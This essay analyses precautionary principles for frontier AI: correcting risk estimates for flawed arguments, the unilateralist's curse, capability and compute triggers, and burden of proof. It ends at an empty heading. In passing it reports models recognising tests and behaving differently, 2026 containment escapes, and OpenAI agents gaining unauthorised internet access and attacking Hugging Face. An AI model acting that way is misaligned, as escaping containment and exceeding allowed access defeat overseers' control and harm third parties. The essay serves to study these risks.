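A company that puts the risk of catastrophe from its new model at one in a million bases that figure on an argument that may contain a mistake. If it does, the true risk could be far higher. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) showed how to adjust a risk estimate for this possibility. They were writing about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, but their mathematics applies to any safety argument.

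### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The company has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. A regulator wants P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. The laws of probability connect the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The company has left out the second half of the formula, which is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed.

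To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company's estimate is one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and puts the risk at 1 percent if it is. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the company's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would hardly change if the company ran more tests of the same kind and cut its estimate to one in a billion. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible would leave the second half of the formula unchanged, because the proof might be wrong.

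The result depends heavily on the two numbers the regulator supplies. The table gives the corrected risk, in chances per million, when the company's estimate is again one in a million. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 1% | Risk if flawed: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 1% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |

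The answers range from 2 in a million to 1 in 100, and a reasonable person could defend most of them, so a regulator can't use the formula to determine the risk. The formula does show that an estimate of "one in a million" means little unless the company can also explain why its argument is so unlikely to be wrong.

The correction matters much less for middling estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a small chance of error might raise a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent. The correction therefore barely changes the estimates of executives who already put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, unless their arguments are quite likely to be flawed. In that case, the risk could be higher or lower than they estimate.

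### Where the probability of a flaw comes from

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on getting them right.

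An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had predicted 4 to 8. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. At the same laboratory, Los Alamos, the Trinity physicists had tried to guard against error by making assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Ord and colleagues think such assumptions are not enough, because they offer no protection against a reaction that nobody has put in the model.

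Their main example is the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Physicists had put the chance that it would convert the Earth into strange matter, a hypothetical substance, at less than 2 in a billion per year. The physicists' argument took about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk they had estimated.

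The physicists' argument did turn out to have a flaw. They had reasoned that natural collisions of the same kind had been happening for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same history even if such disasters were common. The same problem affects any attempt to infer safety from the fact that humanity has not yet gone extinct.

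But when Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. Ord and colleagues use the case as an example of experts' safety arguments failing. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X|not A) may be very small.

AI developers have less to base their safety arguments on than physicists do. These arguments usually assume that a model will behave in use as it did in tests, which is doubtful now that models can often tell when they are being tested. They also assume that the test environment is a good enough copy of the world, that the model can't escape from it, and that the scores are accurate. The containment failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 showed that escape is possible. Those failures don't give us a failure rate, but a 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument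 is flawed would be generous to the developers, and the 1 percent used in the illustration may be too.

The risk of catastrophe when an argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. None of these failures led to a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 10 percent each time an argument failed, there would still be a 59 percent chance that five failures caused no catastrophe.

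One way to cope with the missing numbers is to start from an acceptable level of risk and solve the formula for them. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. They supposed that people would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, out of a world population of 6.5 billion. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified that much confidence. A regulator could use the same method on an AI company, by asking how reliable its safety argument would have to be for the launch to be acceptable, and why the company thinks it is that reliable.

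A company can guard against a flaw in its safety argument by making a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. CERN's physicists argued that any black holes their collider made would evaporate. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. In the illustration, a second argument with its own 1 percent chance of failure would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance that both were flawed. The total risk would then fall from about 100 in a million to about 2 in a million. This works only if the arguments are independent, because two safety arguments that rely on the same tests can fail together.

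Ord and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made a mistake too. In one of their examples, the correction raises a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90 percent chance that the correction is misguided, the best estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original.

### Correcting predictions of doom

The formula also applies to people who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic argues that the probability of extinction is 99 percent. Suppose also that there is a 30 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 10 percent if it is. The corrected risk is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.10 × 0.3, or about 72 percent, which raises the chance of survival from 1 percent to about 28 percent.

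This correction should apply to arguments for near-certain doom at least as much as to companies' arguments for safety. Arguments for doom are hard to check because they have many steps and concern machines that nobody has built. But the correction may not change what anyone should do, since a 72 percent chance of extinction is as good a reason to stop as a 99 percent chance. Someone who wants to carry on has to show not only that the critic's argument is flawed, but also that the risk would be low if that argument failed.

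### The most optimistic developer acts

When several companies could build the same system, a regulator also has to consider which of them will go first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even among people who want only the common good. If any one of several actors can start a project alone, whoever has the highest opinion of it decides whether it starts, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

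In the model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the project would do harm, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. Each actor will wrongly go ahead if its error is more than one standard deviation too high, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five actors, all of them will hold back only 42 percent of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one will go ahead 58 percent of the time, even though each is usually right.

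Actors who understand this can require a higher estimate before they start a project. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, each of two actors should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four should wait for at least 1. A vote works even better, since a majority of the five would wrongly approve the harmful project only about 3 percent of the time. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together. They did so at the Asilomar conference the following February.

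Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never acquire the means to carry out a project because they think it is a bad idea, so a vote among those who have the means leaves them out. The result of a vote among AI companies would therefore be too optimistic if pessimists tend not to found them.

The 58 percent also assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same data and make exactly the same error, the chance that any of them goes ahead falls back to 16 percent, the same as for a single actor. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it is about 41 percent. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes voting less effective as a remedy, because a vote among people who all make the same mistake is no better than one person's opinion.

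Shared optimism is worse than independent errors alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), distinguishes it from the curse in an endnote. The curse arises even when the average estimate is accurate. Suppose all five actors overrate the project by one standard deviation, on top of their independent errors. Each then favours it half the time, at least one goes ahead 97 percent of the time, and a majority vote is no better than a coin toss. AI developers probably have both problems, since several trusted similar barriers in 2026 and were wrong in the same direction.

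The curse also applies to regulators. If any one of five agencies can veto a project whose true value is one standard deviation above zero, at least one will wrongly block it 58 percent of the time. Giving more agencies a veto for the sake of safety therefore also raises the chance of blocking worthwhile projects.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that the curse matters in most of life. A chemist who finds a promising drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Investors back inventors whom most people think deluded, and society gains from the few who are right. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare disasters, under-regulated fields and new technologies, and cites future AI as an example of all three. That still seems right in 2026, when most AI risk management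 is voluntary.

In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history seems to count against their advice, because much of what people now call progress came from mavericks who ignored majority opinion. They reply that all those ventures may have amounted to a single large bet on science, which happened to pay off. If so, the long list of successes is less reassuring than it looks.

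### How tolerated risks add up

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In it, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one model at a time. If a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving n independent releases at 2 percent each is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases it is 49 percent, so extinction is more likely than not, even though the risk accepted for each release was no higher than 2 percent.

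Aaronson's definition doesn't support that use of the number. He described a single bargain, in which one total risk is accepted in exchange for all the answers. A total risk of 2 percent, spread evenly over 35 releases, would allow each release only about 0.06 percent, or 1 in 1,700. Someone would also have to track the total risk across every company, since a developer that uses up the whole allowance leaves nothing for the others.

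The total risk over 35 releases also depends on whether the risks are independent. If the 2 percent reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether AI systems of this general type turn on their makers, then either the first release is fatal or none is, and the total risk is still 2 percent. The risks are probably partly independent. Surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe, but only weak evidence if the next model can do things the last one couldn't.

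Aaronson has used the figure of 2 percent for two different things, which has caused some confusion. Readers took his Faust parameter for an estimate of the actual danger. He denied this in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but then gave about 2 percent as the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely to do so in saving humanity. In *On being wrong about AI*, he joked that he had got his estimate by "rigorous" means, taking the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his most worried friends would think sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends would. The joke is a fair warning about how rough the inputs to these calculations can be. He has since moved towards caution, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name, he urges governments to do the same.

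### When tiny probabilities stop being a guide

Correcting for possible error matters only where there is a plausible way for the activity to cause the harm. Without that limit, the correction can make almost anything look dangerous. If we suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument for a harmless activity's safety is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the expected toll in a population of eight billion is 8,000 deaths. Ord and colleagues considered this problem using the example of a dropped pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. The EU court in the Pfizer case similarly refused to accept purely hypothetical risks.

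Very small probabilities cause trouble even when the mechanism is plausible. In one version of the problem, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging," a stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens an enormous harm if he refuses. However unlikely the man thinks the threat is, the stranger can always name a harm large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better bet. This is an objection to acting on small risks of disaster, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that it isn't relevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny."

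That answer is right about the claims, but some of them have no better basis than Aaronson's average of his friends' opinions. The paper's stronger point is that the engineers who warned against launching the shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Officials still had to choose between launching and waiting, and rough probabilities from experts were the best they had to go on.

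Expected-death calculations become unreliable when they depend almost entirely on how many future people someone chooses to imagine, as Häggström's examples show. He would ignore a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilization, because crossing the street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he takes very seriously but doesn't treat as settling the matter. If he also counts the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, the toll becomes 10 billion. Counting people who might settle other galaxies would make even the 10⁻³⁰ risk intolerable.

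Lottery operators can rely on chances below one in a million because they know exactly how the draw works and can repeat it. But an estimate is unreliable when it is much smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider's safety and spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody understands physics well enough to justify that figure. He was in effect saying "no", and a regulator would have learned more from his reasons than from the number.

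Philosophers have not agreed on a probability below which it is reasonable to ignore a vast harm, but the case for correcting AI companies' estimates doesn't depend on one. A risk of one in ten thousand, as in the first illustration, means 800,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Most people would find that far too many for one product, even without counting future generations. The weak point of this estimate is that it rests on two invented 1 percent figures, and a company that thinks they are too high can try to show why.

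## What sets the rule off

A precautionary rule needs a trigger, the combination of possible harm and evidence that brings the rule into force, because even a well-corrected risk estimate doesn't settle when a developer must act. The best-known objection to precautionary principles is that no trigger can determine this, since any trigger sensitive enough to rule out a dangerous technology will also rule out going without it.

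### The charge that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, urged regulators to reject the strong form of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option open to a regulator, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

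1. A precautionary rule forbids any act that might cause a catastrophe.
2. Building more powerful AI might cause a catastrophe.
3. Not building it might cause a catastrophe too.
4. Therefore the rule forbids both building more powerful AI and not building it.

People have to do one or the other, so they can't obey the rule.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that not building AI might cause a catastrophe is also easy to support if "might" covers every possibility, since a more capable model might have helped to stop a pandemic that kills billions. Defenders of precaution therefore mostly dispute the premise that the rule forbids *any* act that might cause a catastrophe.

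Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they look at some risks and overlook the rest. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a new technology's possible harms matter more to them than its possible benefits. They worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how unlikely a disaster is, and forget that regulation has side effects. Someone who has just read about the attack on Hugging Face may not think of patients waiting for a drug that a better model could help discover. But developers are prone to overlooking the risks, because they see their product's benefits every day and know its worst dangers mainly from forecasts.

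Peterson (2006) tried to prove the charge formally in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He listed requirements that any reasonable decision rule should meet, and proved that no version of the principle can meet them all when a decision may lead to deaths. Roughly, one requirement is that some loss elsewhere can exactly offset a lower chance of a fatal outcome. A rule that puts avoiding fatal outcomes ahead of everything else fails this requirement.

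In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Boyer-Kassem questioned the assumptions of Peterson's proof and the range of cases they cover, but not its logic. Peterson defended his claim in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the proof assumes a decision-maker who can list every outcome, rank them all and judge which are more likely. People usually invoke precaution because they can't do this. The proof is therefore a strong objection to a rule that would demand any sacrifice for the slightest reduction in the chance of death, but a much weaker objection to a rule for cases where nobody can compare the chances.

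### Versions that avoid the contradiction

Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that requiring a minimum of evidence before the rule applies doesn't fix the rule, because the harm from a precaution can meet the same standard. Suppose the rule covers only threats that at least one good study supports. If one study shows that a new model could help people make a weapon, and another shows that delaying the model would leave hospitals open to cyberattack, the rule forbids both the release and the delay.

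Steel's solution has two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. Efficiency means that a decision-maker chooses the cheapest precaution that passes this test. He therefore rejects the premise that a single fixed rule must condemn every option. Decision-makers first choose a safety target, then look for the lowest standard of evidence at which the rule doesn't contradict itself.

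For example, a government might aim to prevent any AI-assisted attack that kills more than 10,000 people. If it counted every conceivable cause of that many deaths, it would have to rule out a permanent ban on new models, since a ban could conceivably cause that many too. So it raises its standard of evidence and counts only dangers that tests on actual models support. The rule may still forbid releasing a model without safeguards, but it would probably allow a three-month delay to add them. If a filter on dangerous biology questions would protect people just as well as the delay, the filter would be the more efficient choice.

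This removes the contradiction, but someone still has to judge whether the harm from a delay meets the standard of evidence, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too.

In *The precautionary principle (with application to the genetic modification of organisms)* (2014), the statistician Nassim Taleb and four colleagues limited the principle to "ruin", meaning harm that is irreversible and so widespread that nobody is left to recover from it. A gambler who bets everything he owns in each round will eventually go broke even if the odds favour him, and his earlier winnings won't help. For the same reason, Taleb and his colleagues would not let ordinary benefits offset a risk of ruin. In a passage Sunstein later quoted, they wrote that "a lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks."

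Their version replaces "catastrophe" with "ruin", which makes it harder to claim that not building AI is just as dangerous. Going without a new drug is a serious loss, but humanity would survive it. Someone could still argue that only advanced AI could stop an engineered plague from killing everyone, in which case both choices carry a risk of ruin. Humanity's long survival without AI doesn't fully answer this argument, because earlier generations did not face engineered plagues.

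Sunstein (2006) also proposed his own principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And probabilities are sometimes unavailable, so the usual calculations don't work. His principle avoids the paralysis because it recommends precautions against catastrophe without forbidding every act that might lead to one.

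### Maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built his version of the principle, published in 2006, on maximin. This is a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities: compare the worst outcome of each option, and take the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a company gives these invented values to the possible outcomes of a new model:

| Choice | If the model would be safe | If the model would be dangerous |
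|---|---|---|
| Build it | 20 | −100 |
| Hold it back | 0 | 0 |

The worst outcome of building the model is −100 and the worst outcome of holding it back is 0, so maximin favours holding it back. It would do so even if the 20 were 20 million, which is why few people accept maximin as a general rule.

Minimax regret, an alternative rule, does take account of missed benefits. The regret of a choice is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome any choice would have produced in the same circumstances. In this example, building the model risks a regret of 100 and holding it back risks 20, so minimax regret also favours holding it back. It would favour building if the benefit were above 100.

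The paralysis objection applies differently here. If holding the model back could also lead to an outcome of −100, the two worst cases are equal and maximin favours neither choice. The company would then get no advice, but at least it wouldn't get contradictory orders.

Gardiner applies maximin only under four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
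- The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

If these conditions aren't met, his rule doesn't apply. It therefore doesn't forbid every act that might cause a catastrophe.

### Do Gardiner's conditions fit frontier AI?

The condition that reliable probabilities are lacking fits AI fairly well. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no good basis for an answer. Some economists object that people's choices always reveal the probabilities they believe in. Sunstein responds that his two Labradors also make choices about risk, but this doesn't make the probabilities inferred from those choices reliable.

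He accepts that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare. A regulator can often at least set bounds, such as between 1 and 5 percent, and may then be able to decide without maximin. If a safeguard costs $500 million and the harm would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth buying if it cuts the probability of the harm by more than 0.05 percentage points. Anyone who believes the AI executives who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more therefore doesn't need Gardiner's rule, because they already have a strong case for precaution from weighing costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

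Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but in Steel's summary of Gardiner's conditions for maximin, the precaution must also ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. One company can't ensure this by holding back its model if another company builds the same thing. A rule that bound every developer would come much closer to ensuring it.

Hopster writes that scholars who disagree about almost everything else in the precautionary principle seem to agree that threats must be realistic. Biological misuse meets this requirement more clearly than permanent loss of control does, just as it more clearly meets the court's standard in the Pfizer case. Sunstein notes that it is puzzling to dismiss a threat as unrealistic while claiming to know nothing about its probability. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking whether anyone has described a way for the harm to happen that is consistent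 with what is known about the models.

The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the benefits they would give up. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with an incurable disease has good reason to care about a faster search for a cure, even if a healthy person with a good income may be content with the world as it is.

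The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as requiring that some outcomes be so bad that no gain could make up for them. People who think this about human extinction can meet the condition even if they want the benefits of AI very much. But his reading replaces a question about how much people want those benefits with a claim about which values outrank others, and people who would accept a tiny risk of extinction for a great gain will reject that claim.

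How much people would give up also depends on the precaution. A permanent ban on more powerful AI would take away all the later benefits, so on the ordinary reading it fails the condition. People would lose much less from a delay of a few months, since they could still use existing models, though some people waiting for help could die in the meantime. Most users would lose almost nothing from a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons. Gardiner's rule therefore most clearly supports narrow precautions.

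Steel and Sunstein object that a rule limited to cheap precautions is trivial, because anyone would take a cheap precaution against a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack suggests that companies sometimes don't, since OpenAI had left out monitors it already used elsewhere. A rule requiring cheap precautions could have helped.

Sunstein's objection to maximin without these limits is stronger. Suppose a society faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and eliminating each one is expensive. If it follows maximin, it could spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for lesser dangers that are 90 percent likely. He also notes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two favourite examples in the case for maximin, now look badly out of date. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability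 and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures what people mean by precaution. It argues that a few practices from navigation capture that meaning better than any single principle. AI developers and lawmakers have mostly taken a similar approach, writing specific triggers for specific dangers.

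### Training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The Act classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

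A common rule of thumb lets people estimate the total in advance. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and each token, or fragment of text, that the developer trains it on:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Using 15 percent more text would put it over.

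A trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training has an advantage when institutions overrate their own safety. A developer can calculate that number before training begins and doesn't have to judge whether its own model is dangerous, so overconfidence has little effect on the result.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model may stay under the threshold. The Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, which covers much of post-training, but not the extra computation a model can use each time it answers a question. The threshold also catches models that pose little danger. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, and developers have since built far more capable models.

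The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. A developer can argue that its model lacks the abilities the Act presumes, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. With these corrections, compute works reasonably well as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, but it's too crude for determining which models a developer must hold back.

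### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen a model's safeguards or hold the model back. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

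To test for these abilities, developers may ask a model difficult questions about laboratory work or give it a copy of a computer network to break into. In an uplift trial, they give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do. The rule takes effect when the developer concludes from such results that the model has, or may have, reached the threshold.

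Capability thresholds come much closer than compute thresholds to what people are afraid of. But a test shows only what a model did under particular conditions, and testers may not know how to get the best performance from it. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. Later post-training or a new software tool can give it an ability it lacked during testing. The definitions also leave room for judgment. A trial can show that people using the model scored higher than people without it, but the company still has to decide whether the difference amounts to "meaningful" help.

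### Incidents

An incident trigger is set off by an event that has already happened, such as a breach, an injury or an escape from a test environment. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must report such incidents without undue delay.

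Harm that a model has already caused is usually better evidence than a test result, because the model did something in the real world that it could do again. But a rule triggered only by harm would take effect too late to prevent extinction, and perhaps too late to prevent an engineered pandemic. Such a rule is precautionary only if a smaller event triggers it before the larger harm occurs.

A rule that required action after a break-in at another company would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A rule that counted any unauthorised internet access would have applied in late May, when an internal team saw agents gaining such access. The second rule gives an earlier warning but more false alarms, since many small irregularities lead to nothing.

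Incident triggers also depend on people noticing an incident and calling it one. A company that monitors its models poorly will record fewer incidents than a careful company and may look safer. If every report leads to a costly halt, staff have a reason to describe a model's escape as a configuration error. A rule could reduce this problem by punishing concealed incidents more severely than reported ones.

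### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers have increasingly taken precautions when they can't show that a model falls short of the threshold, even if they haven't shown that it is dangerous. This reverses the usual treatment of missing evidence in science. Researchers normally assume that an effect doesn't exist until they have evidence for it, and they would rather miss a real effect for a while than announce a false one. A regulator may have good reason to prefer a false alarm, since calling a dangerous model safe could do far more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one.

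Suppose a model crosses a company's threshold if it would let half of all novices complete some dangerous task. The company estimates from tests that its model would let 40 percent do so, but the true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 55 percent. If the rule requires proof of danger, the company doesn't have to act, because part of the range is below 50 percent. If the rule applies whenever the company can't rule out danger, the company must act, because part of the range is above 50 percent. A better test might narrow the range to 35–45 percent, and then neither rule would require action.

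A company that must act only on proof of danger benefits from vague test results. If it must instead act until it can rule danger out, it benefits from precise results, as long as the model really is below the threshold.

Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for Claude Opus 4. It did so in case the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had the ability. In one trial described in the model's system card, its published safety report, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 25 percent with ordinary internet resources and 63 percent with the model's help. The result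 was worrying but inconclusive, because a written plan is still far from a working weapon.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a computer to carry out tasks. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had done so, and turned on the safeguards for that level.

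The GPT-6 Astra case involved a higher threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra, starting with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

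The suspicion about Astra led to a firm classification within 25 days. This is some evidence that OpenAI was right to act before it was sure, though the same company made both judgments. The other two decisions are harder to assess because, if nobody uses a model to make a weapon, outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards worked or the model could never have helped.

In all three cases the developer still released the model. The trigger changed the safeguards and, with Astra, interrupted some internal work. Companies may find it easier to admit that they can't rule out a danger when the admission means adding a filter and some extra security. The same admission would test their caution much more if it meant giving up a product.

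A precautionary rule has to specify the danger and how much confidence is enough to rule it out. If the trigger were only "we cannot rule it out," the rule would always apply, because nobody can rule out every danger from anything, and critics could fairly say it causes paralysis. A workable rule might require a company to act unless tests designed to find a dangerous ability show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model falls below the threshold. The 95 percent should also account for the chance that the tests are flawed, which a statistical margin of error leaves out.

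### Can a developer bind itself?

In each of the three "cannot rule it out" cases, the company that wanted to release the model had written the threshold and measured the model against it, and it could also change the threshold. An overconfident company can go wrong at each stage, by setting the threshold too high, trusting a weak test, or deciding after an awkward result that the old threshold was too strict. NASA's managers similarly loosened their standard when they redefined engine failure to exclude cracked turbine blades.

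Companies revise their triggers. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to say so publicly if it did. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The report came after OpenAI had warned about Astra but before it decided to call the model Critical.

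Companies can revise their thresholds in good faith. Early thresholds were partly guesswork, and a company that could never change them might be stuck with tests that every new model passes or fails. The Hugging Face attack was a good reason to review the rules. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a mistake or is meant to allow a product's release, especially if it comes just before a launch.

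A published trigger still puts some pressure on the company that wrote it. Staff can cite it in arguments with managers, and journalists can compare it with what the company does. But outsiders can't make the company answer, as the dispute over OpenAI's Critical level after the Hugging Face attack showed.

The law can partly enforce the triggers that developers set for themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. A developer can still change its trigger, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

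A company can't bind itself much more tightly than this while it controls the threshold, the test and the revisions. It could give up some of that control by fixing the test and the pass mark before it sees any results, and by letting outsiders run the test. A law could also let a company tighten its trigger immediately but apply a looser one only to models whose training starts after the change.

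## Who must prove safety, and to whom

A developer's safety tests may be inconclusive even if outsiders run them. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. A law can put the burden on an AI developer but set a very low standard, for example by accepting any signed statement that a model is safe.

Suppose a regulator has read all the evidence and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous. The company can release the model if the regulator must show that it is probably dangerous before blocking it, but not if the company must show that the chance is below 1 percent.

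The right standard depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from approving a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Approving the model has the lower expected cost when p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, which means when:

p < B / (B + L)

If approving a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the regulator should approve a model only when the probability that it is dangerous is below 1 percent. If it would be 999 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Nobody can measure these losses precisely for AI, but anyone who proposes a standard of proof has in effect chosen a ratio between them and should defend it.

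### How medicines licensing handles doubt

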